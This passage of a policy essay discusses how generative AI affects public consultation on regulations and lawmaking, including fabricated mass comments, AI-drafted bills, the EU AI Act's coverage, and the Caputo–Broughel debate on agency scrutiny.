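Agencies could not trust the number of comments even before language models became common. Broughel cites an investigation by New York's attorney general that found nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fabricated. Generative AI makes it easy to word each fake comment differently, so software that looks for identical text will no longer find them. In the UK, people can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications.

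Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that an obvious way to stop the flooding is to let each citizen say one thing. This would prevent one company from posing as 10,000 people, but it would work less well for a debt adviser with three separate objections. An agency would also have to verify people's identities, which may deter those who fear the agency.

It should not matter who or what wrote a comment that only makes an argument. If 10,000 machine-written comments point out that a rule contradicts a statute, the agency has to deal with the contradiction once, and sorting software is well suited to reducing the 10,000 to one. Factual claims are harder to handle. If a comment describes a lorry driver who fell asleep because the nearest rest area was closed, the agency cannot tell from the text whether this happened, and a model can generate a thousand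 similar accounts in an afternoon.

Broughel explains why this matters using the economist George Akerlof's theory of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. When buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, they pay less for all of them, and owners of good cars stop selling. Writing a detailed comment used to take knowledge and perhaps a lawyer's time, so receiving one suggested that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. If anyone can now produce one with almost no effort, agencies may discount them all, and people with real knowledge may stop writing.

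But the old system was unfair to people without money. Broughel himself notes that the largest regulated firms have long dominated participation, and he cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's finding that some of them overwhelm agencies with technical material. A small charity that cannot afford a lawyer can now use AI to write a competent comment. An agency could keep this benefit while reducing the flood of comments by asking commenters for evidence it can check, such as the date and place of an accident, and by giving less weight to length and polish.

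The risk to a dialogic process is greatest when every step is automated. Justin Ubert, a Transportation Department official, predicted at an AI summit in January 2026 that humans would eventually only oversee "AI-to-AI interactions". A model could draft a rule, other models could object to it, and the first could sort and answer the objections. The published record might look exemplary, with a reply to every objection, even though no official had considered them.

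### Legislatures and the EU AI Act

Parliaments can face a similar volume of submissions from their own members. *AI for regulation and the (EU) regulation of AI* (Rangone and Megale, 2024) reports that two Italian senators once submitted 82 million algorithm-generated amendments. The Italian Senate now says it uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible obstruction. Italy's lower house supports a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has a system called Ulysses that compares proposals with existing law and shows what the proposals would change. The city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

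Legislators usually do not have to give reasons for their votes, so a machine-written bill does not raise quite the same problem as a machine-written agency explanation. The council members in Porto Alegre could read the text and vote against it. Ulysses probably has more influence, since a member who relies on its comparison may miss a consequence it leaves out.

Rangone and Megale argue that the EU AI Act seems to overlook the use of AI to draft laws and regulations, assess their likely effects, run consultations and turn rules into code. They warn that AI could disadvantage some participants in a consultation, give decision-makers worse information, or favour more or less regulation. In their view, the Act is only partly ready for these problems because it sorts AI systems by risk in advance.

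The list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act covers software that helps judges apply the law but not software that helps a ministry write it, although mistakes in a law may affect everyone to whom it applies. If software grouped a debt adviser's consultation comment under a theme and lost its substance, the adviser could not rely on Article 86 of the Act or on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, because the agency would not have decided anything about the adviser.

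Drafts of laws pass through ministers, committees and votes, but these checks apply mainly to the text. Few ministers or committee members will look for a public comment that the software failed to report. That is a reason to include these uses here, even though they face more checks than a decision on a benefit claim, which a single official may make.

### Caputo and Broughel on scrutiny

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, expects AI to improve government agencies. In an essay that Broughel answered in August 2026, Caputo describes bureaucracy as society's system for "perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale". He argues that AI could improve these functions and make bureaucracy "scrutable", meaning outsiders could examine how it reaches decisions.

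Broughel, an economist, doubts that agencies' main problem is a lack of capacity. He thinks officials shape most decisions before the formal process begins, and that the public process is largely a formality. If so, AI will help them write better justifications for what they already intended to do. An agency could answer every comment at length without changing its mind. He does not claim that comments are useless, and he cites a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Almost all of the 52 offices in the survey reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. This counts somewhat against his view that the process is largely a formality, though the offices were reporting on themselves and the changes could have been as small as a single clause.

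Caputo replied in a note published with Broughel's essay. He agrees with Broughel that more capable agencies might not become more accountable and that legal reforms will probably be necessary. But he thinks Congress, the courts and the public could themselves use powerful AI to oversee agencies.

This would help people find faults that are visible in published documents. A small charity could ask a model whether the agency had answered each of the charity's objections in a 400-page rule, or whether the studies the agency cited support its conclusions. The charity could not learn this way that a minister had promised the outcome to an industry a year earlier, because the promise would not appear in the documents.

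The humanities grants show how AI might also expose an agency's real reasons. Unlike a conversation between officials, the DOGE employees' prompt and ChatGPT's answers were in writing, and Ascher describes them as a kind of smoking gun that is extremely rare in constitutional cases. This supports Caputo, but the exchange came out only in a lawsuit, and under the Transportation Department's policy a similar one could be gone after a week. As long as agencies may destroy such material, Broughel's prediction looks more likely. Congress could change that by requiring agencies to publish the prompts and drafts behind a proposed rule together with the comments on it. Officials would then probably type more carefully and have some of the real discussion in person.
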